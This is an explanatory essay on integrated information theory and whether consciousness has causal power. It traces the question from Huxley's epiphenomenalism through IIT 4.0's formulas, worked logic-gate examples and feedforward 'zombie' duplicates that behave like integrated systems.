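# Integrated information theory and the causal power of consciousness

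## What would it mean for consciousness to do nothing?

Integrated information theory (IIT) is a theory of what consciousness is and which physical systems have it. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed it in 2004, and he and his collaborators have revised its mathematics several times since. They use "consciousness" to mean any experience, such as seeing a blue sky, hearing a tune or having a toothache. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, centre the theory on the claim that an experience is identical to a structure of causal powers that a physical system has over itself. This structure is the whole pattern of ways in which the system's parts, singly and in combination, constrain one another's past and future states. The theory is controversial, and some researchers have dismissed it as unfalsifiable.

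According to IIT, whether a system is conscious depends on how its parts act on one another, and two systems can differ completely in that respect while behaving alike. Proponents therefore accept that a machine could do everything a person does, including complain of toothache, and feel nothing. It is then hard to see what a toothache contributes to a person's behaviour, even though IIT identifies the toothache with a structure of causal powers, which one would expect to do something.

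### The steam whistle

The view that experience contributes nothing to behaviour is much older than IIT. According to epiphenomenalism, physical events in the brain cause mental events, but mental events have no physical effects. In *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History* (1874), the British biologist Thomas Henry Huxley, the view's best-known defender, compared the consciousness of animals to the steam whistle of a locomotive. The engine produces the whistle's sound, but the sound has no effect on the machinery. He extended this view to people, and argued that what we call volition is a symbol in consciousness of the brain state that actually causes the act. William James, who rejected the view, compared an epiphenomenal mind to a shadow that accompanies a traveller without affecting his steps (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Epiphenomenalism*, 1999). A slightly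 weaker version allows mental events to cause other mental events but not physical ones, so it also gives experience no role in explaining behaviour.

Huxley had two quite different reasons for his view, and both have descendants in the argument over IIT.

One of Huxley's arguments was that complicated behaviour seems to go on without consciousness. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epiphenomenalism* describes his cases. A frog that has lost certain parts of its brain no longer starts to move of its own accord, but it still hops and swims, and Huxley took such a frog to be unconscious. He also cited a French soldier who had suffered brain damage in the war of 1870 and occasionally fell into a kind of trance. During these episodes the man walked about, dressed, smoked and ate, but showed no sign of pain when pricked with pins or given strong electric shocks. Huxley conceded that nobody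 could prove the soldier felt nothing. All the evidence that experience was absent also came from behaviour. If IIT is right, it supplies a rule Huxley lacked for deciding from a system's causal structure, whatever its behaviour, that it has no experience.

His other reason came from the physiology of ordinary movement. Muscles move limbs, nerves drive muscles, and other nerves and the sense organs drive those nerves. Physiologists had found no gap in this chain that a feeling would have to fill. On this reasoning, even a wide-awake person's feelings play no part in causing movement.

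### Pain, and a hand on a radiator

Suppose a woman rests her hand on a radiator as it heats up. After a while her palm hurts, and she takes her hand away. A hot stove, the usual example, is less suitable because the hand can withdraw before the pain arrives. An epiphenomenalist will say that pain doesn't cause the withdrawal in slower cases either, though this is harder to see. Someone who says that the woman's pain "does nothing" could mean any of three things.

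The boldest claim is that the pain has no effects. The heat sets off nerve signals, which lead to an event in her brain that causes both the pain and the movement of her arm. The pain and the movement occur together because they share a cause, as a falling barometer and a storm do. Only this claim is epiphenomenalism in Huxley's sense. It is harder to refute than it looks, because an epiphenomenalist can agree that she would have left her hand where it was if it had not hurt. Without the pain, there would have been no such brain event, and so no movement. In the same sense, it may be true that there would have been no storm if the barometer had not fallen, even though the barometer does not cause the storm.

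A weaker claim is that the pain is explanatorily idle, meaning that a full explanation of the movement need not mention it, whether or not it is a cause. Suppose the pain is a brain process on the route from palm to arm. A physiologist who knew which signals reached each neuron on that route, and when each one fired, could fully explain why the arm moved at that moment without mentioning whether any of this hurt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a version of this objection to the view that neural properties and felt qualities necessarily go together. As long as nobody understands why they must, the connection doesn't help us understand how the felt quality could affect behaviour.

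The remaining possibility is that the painful process does move the arm, but not because it is painful. The philosopher Fred Dretske's illustration, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses, is a soprano who shatters a window by singing the word "freedom" on a high note. The word's meaning is irrelevant to the breakage, since any other word at that pitch and volume would also have shattered the glass. Pain may be similar. The process in the woman's brain would move her arm because of the strength and timing of the signals it sends towards the muscles, and the fact that it is a pain would be irrelevant to the movement. Philosophers call this view "property epiphenomenalism" to distinguish it from Huxley's view, which is about events.

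Refuting one of these claims does not necessarily refute the others. If the pain is a brain event, Huxley's version is false, because the pain has whatever effects the brain event has. But property epiphenomenalism could still be true, because the event might have those effects only through its physical properties. Even if the mental properties did matter, they could still be explanatorily idle, because a property can be causally relevant but absent from a complete explanation at a finer grain. The soprano's note breaks the glass because of its pitch, so pitch is causally relevant if anything is. Yet someone who could follow every molecule of air and glass might explain the breakage without using the concept of pitch.

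### Loops, clocks and duplicates

The debate about IIT applies these questions to feedforward and recurrent systems. In a feedforward system, influence runs from input to output and never returns to an earlier unit. In a much simplified reflex, for example, a receptor in the skin excites a cell in the spinal cord, the cell excites a muscle, and nothing travels back. A recurrent system has loops, so a unit can affect its own later states through other units. Two lamps facing each other form a loop if each has a sensor that switches it on when it detects light. Once somebody lights one of them, each keeps the other on. The brain is full of loops, though they are far more elaborate.

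IIT requires a conscious system to be integrated, which means roughly that cutting it anywhere would reduce its power over itself. A purely feedforward system fails this requirement because its later units have no power over its earlier ones. Its integrated information is exactly zero, and Albantakis and colleagues conclude that it cannot be conscious. A recurrent system can be conscious, but not every loop is sufficient.

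Unlike a feedforward system, an ordinary computer has many loops in its circuits, and its memory depends on them. It is also digital and clocked, so a regular signal makes its storage elements update in step. Between ticks, a processor carries out small operations on data that it fetches from a separate memory. If a programmer simulates a million neurons that excite one another in loops, a serial processor works out the state of one neuron after another, using the same circuits for each. The loops between the neurons are part of what the program describes, while the physical influences inside the machine follow another pattern. As *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on how to assess consciousness in AI, points out, simulated integration therefore does not give such a machine the cause-effect structure of the thing simulated. IIT's proponents have long held this view. Tononi and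 Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, concluded that digital computers would experience "next to nothing" even if they ran faithful simulations of a human brain.

A functional duplicate of a system gives the same outputs for the same inputs, whatever its inner workings. Huxley quotes an early version of the idea from the Genevan naturalist Charles Bonnet, who imagined an automaton that exactly imitates all the actions of a man. Bonnet's automaton would also copy the motions inside the body, but the duplicates that matter for IIT only need to match in inputs and outputs.

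IIT rules out the zombies of philosophy, creatures with all the physical causes of our behaviour and no mental life. The theory derives a system's cause-effect structure from its physical parts, their present state and how they act on one another, so two systems that agree in all of these either have the same experience or both have none. The unconscious duplicate that IIT allows is physically different from the person it imitates. It is more troublesome than the zombie, which only has to be conceivable, because an engineer could at least in principle build one. Albantakis (2021), in *What we are is more than what we do*, cites established theorems of computer science for the claim that a system without feedback can in general perform any computation, though she grants that this may not always be practical.

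### Two threats

Such a duplicate of the woman might be a feedforward network or a programmed computer, with an artificial arm and hand. It rests its hand on the radiator, withdraws it after the same delay, and says that its palm hurts. According to IIT, the duplicate feels no pain, or at least nothing like hers. Since the behaviour occurs without the experience, this may suggest that the woman's experience was not responsible for her behaviour either. A more careful form of this reasoning is the dispensability argument, which holds that a pattern of causation contributes nothing causally if the states it leads to would have had the same effects however they arose.

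Functionalism does not face this threat. Functionalists define a mental state by what it does, that is, by its place between inputs, other states and outputs. A functionalist who thinks that the duplicate has states playing the same roles will say that it is in pain. IIT's proponents cannot say this because, as Shanahan (2015) notes in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, functionalism about consciousness is false on their theory. They have to say that the machine feels nothing even though it behaves the same.

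The other threat arises in the woman's brain even without a machine. Each neuron fires because of the signals that reach it and the condition it is in, and once all the neurons have done so, her arm moves. If the neurons already cause everything, it is unclear what is left for the structure as a whole to cause. Owen (2020) illustrates the worry in *The Causal Efficacy of Consciousness* with a mother who wants her son to give to charity. She wires him to a device that shocks his hand open as the collection plate goes by, and the money drops in. The boy may sincerely wish to give it, but the shock and the reflex would have opened his hand without the wish. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim developed the general form of the problem, the causal exclusion argument, which holds that if physical causes are sufficient, mental properties distinct from them have nothing left to cause.

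The two threats are independent. The duplicate is a threat because of what IIT implies about a second system. If nobody could ever build one, or if every duplicate turned out to be conscious, the neurons in the first system might still do all the causing. Conversely, even if someone showed that the woman's experience is a cause over and above her neurons, a critic could still point to the machine and ask why the behaviour needed that cause. The threats also concern different senses of idleness. The exclusion argument challenges the claim that consciousness causes behaviour, or that it does so in virtue of being consciousness. The duplicate raises the further suspicion that an explanation of the behaviour could leave consciousness out, whether or not it is a cause.

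### Why the theory cannot settle for a by-product

Huxley thought that consciousness was real but had no effects. Few people like that view, but it isn't contradictory. IIT's proponents cannot consistently hold it because, under their principle of being, to exist in physical terms is to have cause-effect power. Albantakis and colleagues relate this principle to a passage in Plato's *Sophist*, according to which anything is real if it has the power either to act on something else or to be affected by something. They note that their own principle differs by requiring both powers.

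An epiphenomenal mind would pass Plato's test for existence but fail IIT's. Brain events produce it, so it is affected by something, which is enough for Plato. IIT also requires it to make a difference to something, and because it doesn't, it does not physically exist. Owen argues that if consciousness has no causal power, then by the theory's own criterion there is no consciousness, which contradicts IIT's starting axiom that experience exists. Proponents of IIT regard this axiom as beyond doubt, since doubting one's experience is itself an experience. They would therefore have to give up either the axiom or their account of existence, and little of the theory would be left after giving up either. A successful objection that consciousness has no causal power would thus refute IIT, while it would only be a difficulty for another theory of consciousness.

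It is less clear how much causal power would be enough. The criterion requires a conscious system to make a difference within itself, which is not obviously the same as making a difference to whether a hand stays on a radiator. Owen reads the commitment more strongly, as requiring physical effects that somebody could discern. Albantakis and colleagues want more than a power that never shows in behaviour. They ask whether experience is simply "along for the ride" while the brain performs its functions, and answer that on IIT people have true free will, and that people, not their neurons, are responsible for what they do. In the same paper they maintain that consciousness is a matter of being, not doing, and that a computer program could behave indistinguishably from a human being while experiencing nothing, or nearly nothing.

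## What is intrinsic cause-effect power, and why call it experience?

IIT's proponents start by listing the features that every experience must have, then ask what a physical system such as the brain would need in order to have matching features. Their answer is a set of requirements on how the system's parts affect one another. Anyone who knew how each part responds to the others could in principle check whether the system meets these requirements.

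### From axioms to postulates

Proponents start with the axiom that experience exists, which they number zero. Albantakis and colleagues add five more, each naming a feature of every experience. The experience of the woman whose palm hurts on the radiator has all five. It exists for her and for nobody else (intrinsicality). It is this particular experience and no other (information). She feels the pain and sees the room in a single experience, which does not divide into one of feeling and one of seeing (integration). It has a definite extent, which includes the radiator in front of her but not the wall behind her head (exclusion). It has a structure, in which the pain is in the palm and the palm is part of the hand (composition).

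A feature of experience qualifies as an axiom only if no one can conceive of an experience without it. According to Albantakis and colleagues, space, time, emotion and a sense of self fail this test because people can conceive of experiences that lack them and sometimes have such experiences in dreams, in meditation or on drugs. They hold that five features pass, including exclusion. In *Integrated information theory*, a review that partly defends and partly criticises the theory, Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) accept exclusion as a reasonable assumption but do not think that introspection makes it obvious.

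Each axiom has a physical counterpart, which proponents call a postulate. They use "physical" operationally, to mean whatever an observer can manipulate and observe. Anything physical in this sense has cause-effect power, meaning it can both be affected and have effects. To measure that power, an experimenter sets a system's units to some state, regardless of what they would have done on their own, and records the probability of each next state. Repeating this for every state yields a table of these probabilities, called a transition probability matrix. Proponents want their physical description to include nothing beyond this matrix, not even mass or charge.

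The five remaining postulates say what kind of cause-effect power a conscious system needs:

- It must be power over the system itself (intrinsicality).
- It must single out one particular earlier state and one particular later state (information).
- It must belong to the system as a whole, so that dividing the system would reduce it (integration).
- It must belong to one definite set of units (exclusion).
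- Subsets of the units must have powers over subsets, and these must fit together in a structure (composition).

These requirements do not follow deductively from the axioms. Albantakis and colleagues call the step an inference to a good explanation, and it depends on the assumptions that a world exists outside experience and that a complete account of that world needs only its smallest manipulable units. They also hold that the postulates are jointly sufficient for consciousness, because no further feature is essential to experience. This claim is bolder, because something could be necessary for experience without being a feature of it. A flame needs oxygen, although you cannot tell this by looking at the flame, and experience might similarly need a living body, for example.

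### Two gates and a switch

Two logic gates are enough to show how the measurement works. Gate A takes the value of B XOR x, where x is an input from a switch outside the pair. XOR gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and otherwise gives 0. Gate B copies A. Both gates update together at each clock tick.

The switch has been at 0 for some time and stays there. XOR with 0 changes nothing, so A copies B while B copies A, and the two gates swap values at every tick. If A is 0 and B is 1 at present, then A will be 1 and B will be 0 at the next tick. They must also have had those values at the last tick, since only that state leads to the present one.

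IIT 4.0 measures how much power the present state has over a possible next state with a quantity called intrinsic information. In a slightly simplified notation, with s for the present state and e for a possible effect, the formula is

ii(effect) = P(e | s) × log₂ [ P(e | s) / P(e) ]

Here P(e | s) is the probability that setting the system to s leads to e. P(e) is the probability of e by chance, which is the average of that probability over all the states the system could be set to, weighted equally. In the loop, s leads to "A is 1, B is 0" with certainty, and none of the other three possible states does. So P(e | s) is 1, P(e) is ¼, and the loop has log₂ 4 = 2 units of intrinsic information about its effect. Proponents call these units ibits, short for intrinsic bits.

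The logarithm measures how far the present state raises the probability of the effect above chance. The factor in front of it penalizes spreading that power over several outcomes. If s led to e only half the time, the logarithm would drop to 1 and the factor would halve that to ½ ibit.

Since existence requires taking a difference as well as making one, a second formula looks backwards, with c for a possible earlier state:

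ii(cause) = P(c | s) × log₂ [ P(s | c) / P(s) ]

P(s | c) is the probability that c would produce the present state, and P(s) is the average of that probability over all possible earlier states. P(c | s) is the probability that c came before the present state, calculated from the other two by Bayes' rule, assuming all earlier states were equally likely beforehand. For the loop, the result is again 2 ibits. When several causes or effects are possible, the system "specifies" the cause and the effect with the highest values. Here the specified cause and effect are the same state, A at 1 and B at 0.

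### What a cut destroys

Two ibits in each direction do not make the gates one system, because two unconnected gates that each copied only themselves would also score 2. The integration postulate therefore requires measuring how much intrinsic information is lost when the system is divided into parts.

A cut in IIT 4.0 can run in one direction only. It replaces what one part receives from another with noise, so that a gate at the receiving end sees 0 or 1 with equal probability, and it may leave the signals the other way intact. The loss is

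φ(effect) = P(e | s) × log₂ [ P(e | s) / P_cut(e | s) ]

φ(cause) = P(c | s) × log₂ [ P(s | c) / P_cut(s | c) ]

where P_cut is the probability after the cut, and any negative result counts as zero. These have the same form as the formulas for intrinsic information, with the probability after the cut in place of the chance probability. For each cut, the smaller of the two losses counts. Proponents justify this by a principle of minimal existence, that "nothing exists more than the least it exists": a system whose effects are integrated but whose causes are not fails a requirement, and a high score on the other side cannot make up for it.

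With two gates there are three possible cuts. The effects are as follows, and the losses on the cause side are the same.

| Link cut | P(A is next 1) | P(B is next 0) | P(both) | Loss in ibits | Loss per link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | – | – |
| B to A | ½ | 1 | ½ | 1 | 1 |
| A to B | 1 | ½ | ½ | 1 | 1 |
| Both | ½ | ½ | ¼ | 2 | 2 ÷ 2 = 1 |

System integrated information, φs, is the loss from cutting the system at its weakest point, the minimum partition. A cut through many connections usually causes a larger loss than a cut through few, even when the many are weak. Albantakis and colleagues therefore divide each cut's loss by the largest loss that such a cut could cause in any system of the same units, which equals the number of possible connections the cut affects. The minimum partition is the cut with the lowest ratio, and φs is its loss before the division. In the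 loop, all three cuts have a ratio of 1. Ties go to the cut with the largest undivided loss, which here is the cut through both links, so φs is 2 ibits.

Simply choosing the least damaging cut would have given a φs of 1. The exact value depends on a convention, and Albantakis and colleagues list how to resolve ties among the choices still open to evaluation. Whether φs is above zero depends less on the convention, since every cut here does some damage.

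If the link from B to A is removed, A just takes the value of the switch x. In the same present state, with A at 0 and B at 1, A will be 0 at the next tick because the switch is at 0, and B will be 0 because A is 0 now. Cutting from B to A changes no probabilities, because B already has no effect on A. The ratio inside the logarithm is therefore 1 and the loss is zero, for causes as well as effects. Cutting from A to B would still cause a loss, but φs is measured at the minimum partition, so it is zero. The same is true of any system with a part that cannot affect the rest or that the rest cannot affect, whatever its other connections.

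The loop's score also depends on the switch, which is outside the loop. If a coin toss had set the switch at each tick, its last position could not be inferred from its present one. The formula for causes would then average over both positions, so B's earlier value would make no difference to the probability that A is now 0, and φs would be zero even with both links in place. Albantakis and colleagues also count the treatment of such background conditions among their open choices.

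With the switch left alone, the pair of gates is a complex, because its φs is higher than that of any overlapping set of units. A single gate has no power over its own next value, and a set that included the switch would have a φs of zero, since the gates cannot affect the switch. IIT's proponents have to accept that two gates like these have some sort of experience. In *Only what exists can cause*, Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues (2022) call the many tiny complexes that their theory implies "dust", and presume that none of them feels like much.

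### A requirement to be a little unreliable

A recent revision of the theory would deny that a deterministic loop has power over itself. In *Intrinsic cause-effect power*, Mayner, Marshall and Tononi (2025) consider a single unit that always copies its own value. An experimenter can discover this rule by setting the unit to 1 and then to 0. But if the unit is left alone at 1, it stays at 1 forever, and the unit itself provides no alternative against which being 1 could make a difference. They conclude that a system needs some indeterminism of its own to have power over itself.

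Their measure of it, intrinsic differentiation, is −log₂ P(e | s) on the effect side, with a matching formula for causes. It is zero when the next state is certain and rises as that state becomes less certain. The older intrinsic information, which they rename intrinsic specification, increases with reliability. Under the revised rule, φs can't exceed the smaller of the two measures. A single unit that keeps its value with probability p now has its highest φs, 0.427 ibits, at p = 0.744. Its φs is zero if it is perfectly reliable or perfectly random.

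The noiseless loop has no differentiation, so its φs falls from 2 to 0 under the revised rule. If each gate gives the correct output nine times in ten, the predicted next state has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. The IIT 4.0 rule gives about 1.37 ibits and the revised rule about 0.30. Both rules give zero without the link from B to A, so the revised rule still distinguishes the loop from the broken loop if the gates sometimes make errors.

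One awkward consequence is that ordinary circuitry would score close to zero on the revised measure at the level of logic gates, however it was wired, because engineers build gates to err as rarely as possible. Mayner and colleagues expect differentiation to be greater when groups of smaller units are treated as single units, as neurons might be, because many fine-grained patterns correspond to the same coarse state. Their small examples can't establish how much differentiation a brain has, which is an empirical question.

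### From a number to a structure

φs picks out which units form a complex, but one number could hardly describe what a toothache is like and how it differs from a tune. For that, IIT turns to the composition postulate and examines the power of every subset of the complex.

A subset contributes a "distinction" if it links a cause and an effect within the complex and would lose something if split up. In the loop with the switch at 0, gate A is 0 because B was 0, and its being 0 means that B will be 0. Gate B is 1 because A was 1, and its being 1 means that A will be 1. Each distinction has a value of 1 ibit. The two gates together do not contribute a third distinction, because they jointly cause only what A and B cause separately.

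Distinctions form a "relation" when their causes or effects concern the same units in the same states. A relation can also hold between the cause and the effect of a single distinction. This happens twice in the loop, since A's cause and effect both concern B at 0, and B's both concern A at 1. Each relation adds another ibit. The two distinctions and two relations make up the loop's cause-effect structure, or Φ-structure, and their values add up to its Φ, which is 4. Proponents take the arrangement of the structure to be the quality of an experience, and Φ to be its quantity.

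If the switch had been at 1 all along, A would have taken the opposite of B's value. With the gates in the same present state, φs would still be 2. But each gate's cause and effect would involve the other gate in opposite states, so the relations would disappear and Φ would fall to 2. Two systems can therefore be equally integrated but have different structures.

The gap widens quickly with size. Albantakis and colleagues analysed a ring of six somewhat noisy units, each copying the one before it. The ring is a complex with a φs of 1.74 ibits, but it has only the six simplest distinctions, few relations and a Φ of 7.65. A lattice of six units with more varied cross-connections has 27 distinctions, over 1.5 million relations among them, and a Φ of 11,452. Albantakis and colleagues suggest that the back of the cerebral cortex, which has a lattice-like organisation, is a plausible location for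 human consciousness. Barrett and colleagues consider the theory's account of why visual space feels extended a notable achievement. On this account, the causes and effects of units in a grid overlap in the same pattern as the spots one can pick out in a visual scene.

They are less impressed by the claim that the theory quantifies experience. Nobody has calculated Φ for any real physical system, and they argue that Φ isn't even well defined for one. Researchers have instead measured proxies in human brains, such as how complex a response a magnetic pulse evokes. Those measurements support a link between consciousness and integration but do not test the formulas. Albantakis and colleagues accept that the full analysis is feasible only for idealised systems of a few units.

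### Power that nothing exercises

If both gates in the earlier loop start at 0, with the switch at 0, A and B copy each other and nothing ever changes. Yet φs is still 2 and Φ is still 4, as when the gates were swapping values. The formulas compare what follows from the present state with what would follow if somebody set the gates differently, and none of those other states has to occur.

Now suppose someone fixes A permanently at 0. Both gates still show 0 at every tick, but B no longer has any power over A, so φs is zero and there is no complex. The two pairs have identical histories and differ only in what would have happened if someone had interfered with them.

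Albantakis and colleagues make the same point with a network of five units. When all five worked and one particular unit was on, the network had 23 distinctions and a Φ of 22.26. Switching that unit off left the number of distinctions unchanged and lowered Φ somewhat. When they fixed it in the off state, it dropped out of the complex, leaving four units with 14 distinctions and a Φ of 3.35. They predict that silent neurons in the relevant part of the brain contribute to experience as long as they could fire, and stop contributing if something disables them. According to the theory, a wholly silent but working cortex could even support an experience, perhaps one of empty space or "pure presence".

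In *Only what exists can cause*, Tononi and colleagues put the view as "the actual is the potential". On this view, what something physically is consists in what it could do and undergo, so its cause-effect power includes both power it is exercising and power it never will. Some properties are naturally understood this way, such as the fragility of a glass in its box. But if nobody drops the glass, its fragility doesn't break anything, and showing that a system has a power does not yet show that the power caused a particular event.

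### The identity, and an argument from it

IIT links this mathematics to feeling by claiming that an experience is identical to the Φ-structure of a complex, which its proponents call an explanatory identity. According to *The Fundamental Identity*, a page of their online guide to the theory, every property of the experience should have a corresponding property of the structure that accounts for it. On this view, the woman's pain is identical to the structure, not to her neurons. Her neurons are the substrate, which a researcher can observe and manipulate to work out the structure. Proponents deny that the substrate generates the experience as a separate product.

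The identity supports a short argument that consciousness has causal power:

1. An experience is a Φ-structure.
2. A Φ-structure is a structure of causal power.
3. So an experience has causal power.

A proponent interviewed in Nautilus' *What Counts as Consciousness* sums this up by saying that consciousness "ultimately is causal power upon itself". If the argument works, epiphenomenalism is false because of what experience is, and nobody needs to look for a separate influence of mind on matter.

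The argument depends heavily on how strictly one reads the first premise. If the experience and the structure are strictly identical, the experience has the structure's causal power, just as water dissolves salt if water is H₂O and H₂O dissolves salt. But one thing can account for every feature of another without the two sharing their causal powers. A score may account for every note of a performance, for example, but the orchestra makes the sound. The word "explanatory" allows this weaker reading of the premise.

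Proponents' statements support both a strict and an explanatory reading of the identity. Albantakis and colleagues write that they do not mean a correspondence between two separate things, which suggests strict identity. But they then explain that the identity is explanatory, meaning that the subjective feeling can be explained objectively, in terms of cause-effect power. Mindt (2021), in *Not All Structure and Dynamics Are Equal*, describes it as an identity between properties of experience and properties of the structure. Barrett and colleagues distinguish a "strong" IIT, which strictly identifies experiences with the theory's quantities, from a "weak" IIT, which looks for physical measures that help explain consciousness in particular experimental settings. The brain measurements are compatible with weak IIT, but the argument for causal power depends on the strong version.

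Even a strict identity can seem unexplained. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that physical descriptions capture only structure and dynamics (how things are arranged and how they change), and that no such description explains why anything feels like something. Mindt had earlier concluded that IIT was open to this objection. He changed his mind in the 2021 paper, arguing that Chalmers had considered only structure as an outside observer describes it, while IIT concerns structure that a system has for itself. If Chalmers is right after all, the first premise may still be true, but the mathematics would give no reason to believe it.

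The second premise is less secure than its wording suggests. Barrett and colleagues warn against confusing the cause-effect structure with physical causal structure in the usual sense, which is the set of causal interactions between a system's components. In the loop, the only such interactions are A acting on B and B acting on A. The Φ-structure also contains relations, such as the one that binds A's cause to its effect because both concern B at 0. A critic can agree that the gates act on each other and ask what that relation does beyond this. Proponents would answer that relations inherit their existence from the causes and effects they bind. That makes relations part of how the power is organised, but it doesn't obviously make them further powers.

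The argument also moves from saying that experience is causal power to saying that it has causal power. Solubility is a power of sugar, but what dissolves in tea is the sugar, not its solubility. Similarly, one might say that the neurons have the power and that the structure is merely the power they have. Tononi and colleagues reject the comparison because they recognise no underlying stuff with a nature of its own, only powers "all the way down". On this view, there is no sugar apart from what it can do and undergo, and no further owner of the complex's powers. This reply relies on a claim about what truly exists, which goes well beyond the formulas.

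Even if one accepts all of this, the conclusion concerns only a system's power over itself. For example, a lamp could be connected to gate A so that the lamp lights whenever A is 1. As long as the lamp does not affect the gates, φs and the whole Φ-structure stay the same, because both describe only what the gates do to each other.

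## How can a system without integration behave the same?

Tononi and Koch give examples of feedforward networks that find faces in pictures, read postal codes and detect credit card fraud, and they regard all of these networks as unconscious. Such tasks suit a one-way system because an input goes in at one end and an answer comes out at the other. It is harder to see how a system without loops could match one whose behaviour depends on its loops, as a brain's does. Researchers have described three ways to do this, which differ in how long the match lasts, how many parts it takes and how much integration remains.

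### Unfolding a loop

The pair of gates analysed earlier is small enough to work through by hand. Gate A takes the value of B XOR x, where x is the position of an outside switch, and gate B copies A. Suppose that B controls a lamp, so that B's value is the loop's output, and that someone may flip the switch at any time. Let A0 and B0 be the starting values, x0 the position of the switch at the start, x1 its position one tick later, and so on. Applying the two rules over and over gives these values:

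| Step | Gate A | Gate B (the lamp) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B0 XOR x0 | A0 |
| 2 | A0 XOR x1 | B0 XOR x0 |
| 3 | B0 XOR x0 XOR x2 | A0 XOR x1 |
| 4 | A0 XOR x1 XOR x3 | B0 XOR x0 XOR x2 |

A chain of XORs gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. So the lamp is on at step 4 if an odd number of B0, x0 and x2 are 1. If B starts at 1 and the switch is on at tick 2 but not at the start, two of the three are 1, so the lamp is off.

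Four gates in a row can produce the same value without a loop. The first computes B0 XOR x0, the second copies the first, the third computes the XOR of the second and x2, and the fourth copies the third. After four ticks, the fourth gate has the value that B has in the loop. The four gates compute what A, B, A and B compute at successive steps, with a separate gate in the unfolded circuit each time the loop would reuse one.

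This row gives the right answer only at the fourth tick. To match the loop's lamp at every tick, a circuit must also keep earlier positions of the switch. Five copying gates in a row can do this. The first copies the switch and each of the others copies the gate before it, so past positions move along the row one place per tick. A sixth gate takes the XOR of the first, third and fifth, and controls the lamp. If the row starts with A0 in its first gate, B0 in its second and 0 in the rest, and the lamp's gate starts at B0, the lamp behaves like the loop's for five ticks, however the switch is set. By the sixth tick B0 has dropped off the end of the row, and if B0 was 1, the lamp is wrong.

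Adding two more copying gates, with the lamp's gate also taking input from the last of them, extends the match by two ticks. Matching the loop for 101 ticks therefore takes 102 gates, while the loop itself has only two. No finite circuit of this kind can match the loop forever, because the loop's output at even steps always depends on x0, and a row of copying gates eventually loses x0.

Tononi and Koch state that for any neural network with feedback, there is a feedforward network that approximates its responses to inputs, as long as the computation has a maximum number of steps. They add that the feedforward network will generally need many more nodes and connections. The simplest way to build one is to copy the whole network for each step, so *n* units over *T* steps become roughly *n* × *T* units. This is small compared with a table that lists the right output for every possible input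 history. With one switch as the input, such a table would double in length at every step and pass a million rows at step 20.

Reproducing a brain's behavior this way would still take an enormous number of units. Suppose, very crudely, that each of the brain's 86 billion nerve cells is a simple unit that updates a thousand times a second. Reproducing one minute of the behavior of the woman with her hand on the radiator would then take 60,000 copies of her brain, or about five quadrillion units, which nobody will build. The circuit's time limit doesn't help IIT in principle, though, because human lives are also finite. Eighty years is about 2.5 trillion steps, and a large enough circuit could run for longer than that.

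Such a circuit has a φs of zero however large it is, like any feedforward system. It does not even contain the "dust" of tiny complexes that, according to IIT, most things contain, because no gate takes its own value as an input. When nobody touches the switch, the loop has a φs of 2 ibits under IIT 4.0, and the lamps match then too.

IIT's proponents Tononi and Koch wrote in 2014 that a purely feedforward system with the input-output behaviour of a human brain would pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. It would also have zero Φ, and so be a "perfect" zombie. They concluded that no test of behaviour could settle whether a machine is conscious, and that this requires looking at its circuits. Albantakis and colleagues still separated behaviour from experience when they rewrote the theory's mathematics as IIT 4.0. Critics have since used unfolding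 to argue that IIT is untestable, but both sides accept the construction.

### A duplicate of the same size

Unfolding a system removes its loops but also makes it larger, so the difference in size might be what matters. A loop lets two gates do the work of a hundred, so integrated information might only measure how economically a system uses its parts. Hanson and Walker (2019) tested this idea in *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies* by constructing duplicates with exactly as many states as the originals.

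Their simplest example starts with an AND gate and an OR gate, each taking input from both. The AND gate will be 1 at the next tick if both gates are 1 now, and the OR gate will be 1 if at least one of them is. The gates affect each other, and the pair has Φ above zero in all four states. The duplicate also has two gates, but it encodes each state of the original differently. Its first gate is 1 if the original gates differ, and its second gate has the value of the original OR gate.

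| Original now (AND, OR) | Original next | Duplicate now | Duplicate next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the original gates differ now, they will differ at the next tick, and if they agree now, they will still agree. The duplicate's first gate records whether they differ, so it can copy its own state. The second gate records the state of the original OR gate, so it has to be 1 at the next tick if either original gate is 1 now. At least one of them is 1 whenever the original gates differ or the OR gate is 1, which makes the second gate an OR of the duplicate's two gates. Influence runs only from the first gate to the second, so the pair is not integrated. Yet each state of the original corresponds to one state of the duplicate, and the two systems move through corresponding states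 in step.

The same recoding works for A and B, even while someone flips the switch. A gate D replaces A and is 1 when A and B would differ. In the loop, B next takes A's value, which is B's current value, flipped if the two differ. B's next value is therefore B XOR D. The loop also swaps the two values, which preserves any difference between them, and the switch, when on, flips one of them, so D's next value is D XOR x. D takes no input from B, so there is no loop between the new gates. B still has the same value at every tick as in the original loop, and the lamp is always correct.

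Hanson and Walker also describe a system of two XNOR gates, which output 1 when their inputs agree, and one XOR gate. Its Φ is above zero in every state for which they could calculate it. In the duplicate, the first gate flips its own state at every tick, the second keeps its state, and the third copies the second. The first gate has no connection to the other two, so the duplicate is two separate machines.

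Not every system has a duplicate of this sort. The states must divide into two equal groups such that all the states in a group move to the same group. Each group must then divide into halves that also move together, and so on until each group contains a single state. Hanson and Walker know of no general way to tell in advance whether a system allows this. They accept that some three-gate systems have too little redundancy in their behaviour to do without feedback at that size. Such systems still have one-way duplicates, by a theorem that the mathematicians Krohn and Rhodes proved in the 1960s, but the duplicates may need more states than the originals. The paper does not show that a brain has a duplicate of its own size. But its examples show that integration is not merely a measure of economy, since both systems in each pair are equally economical.

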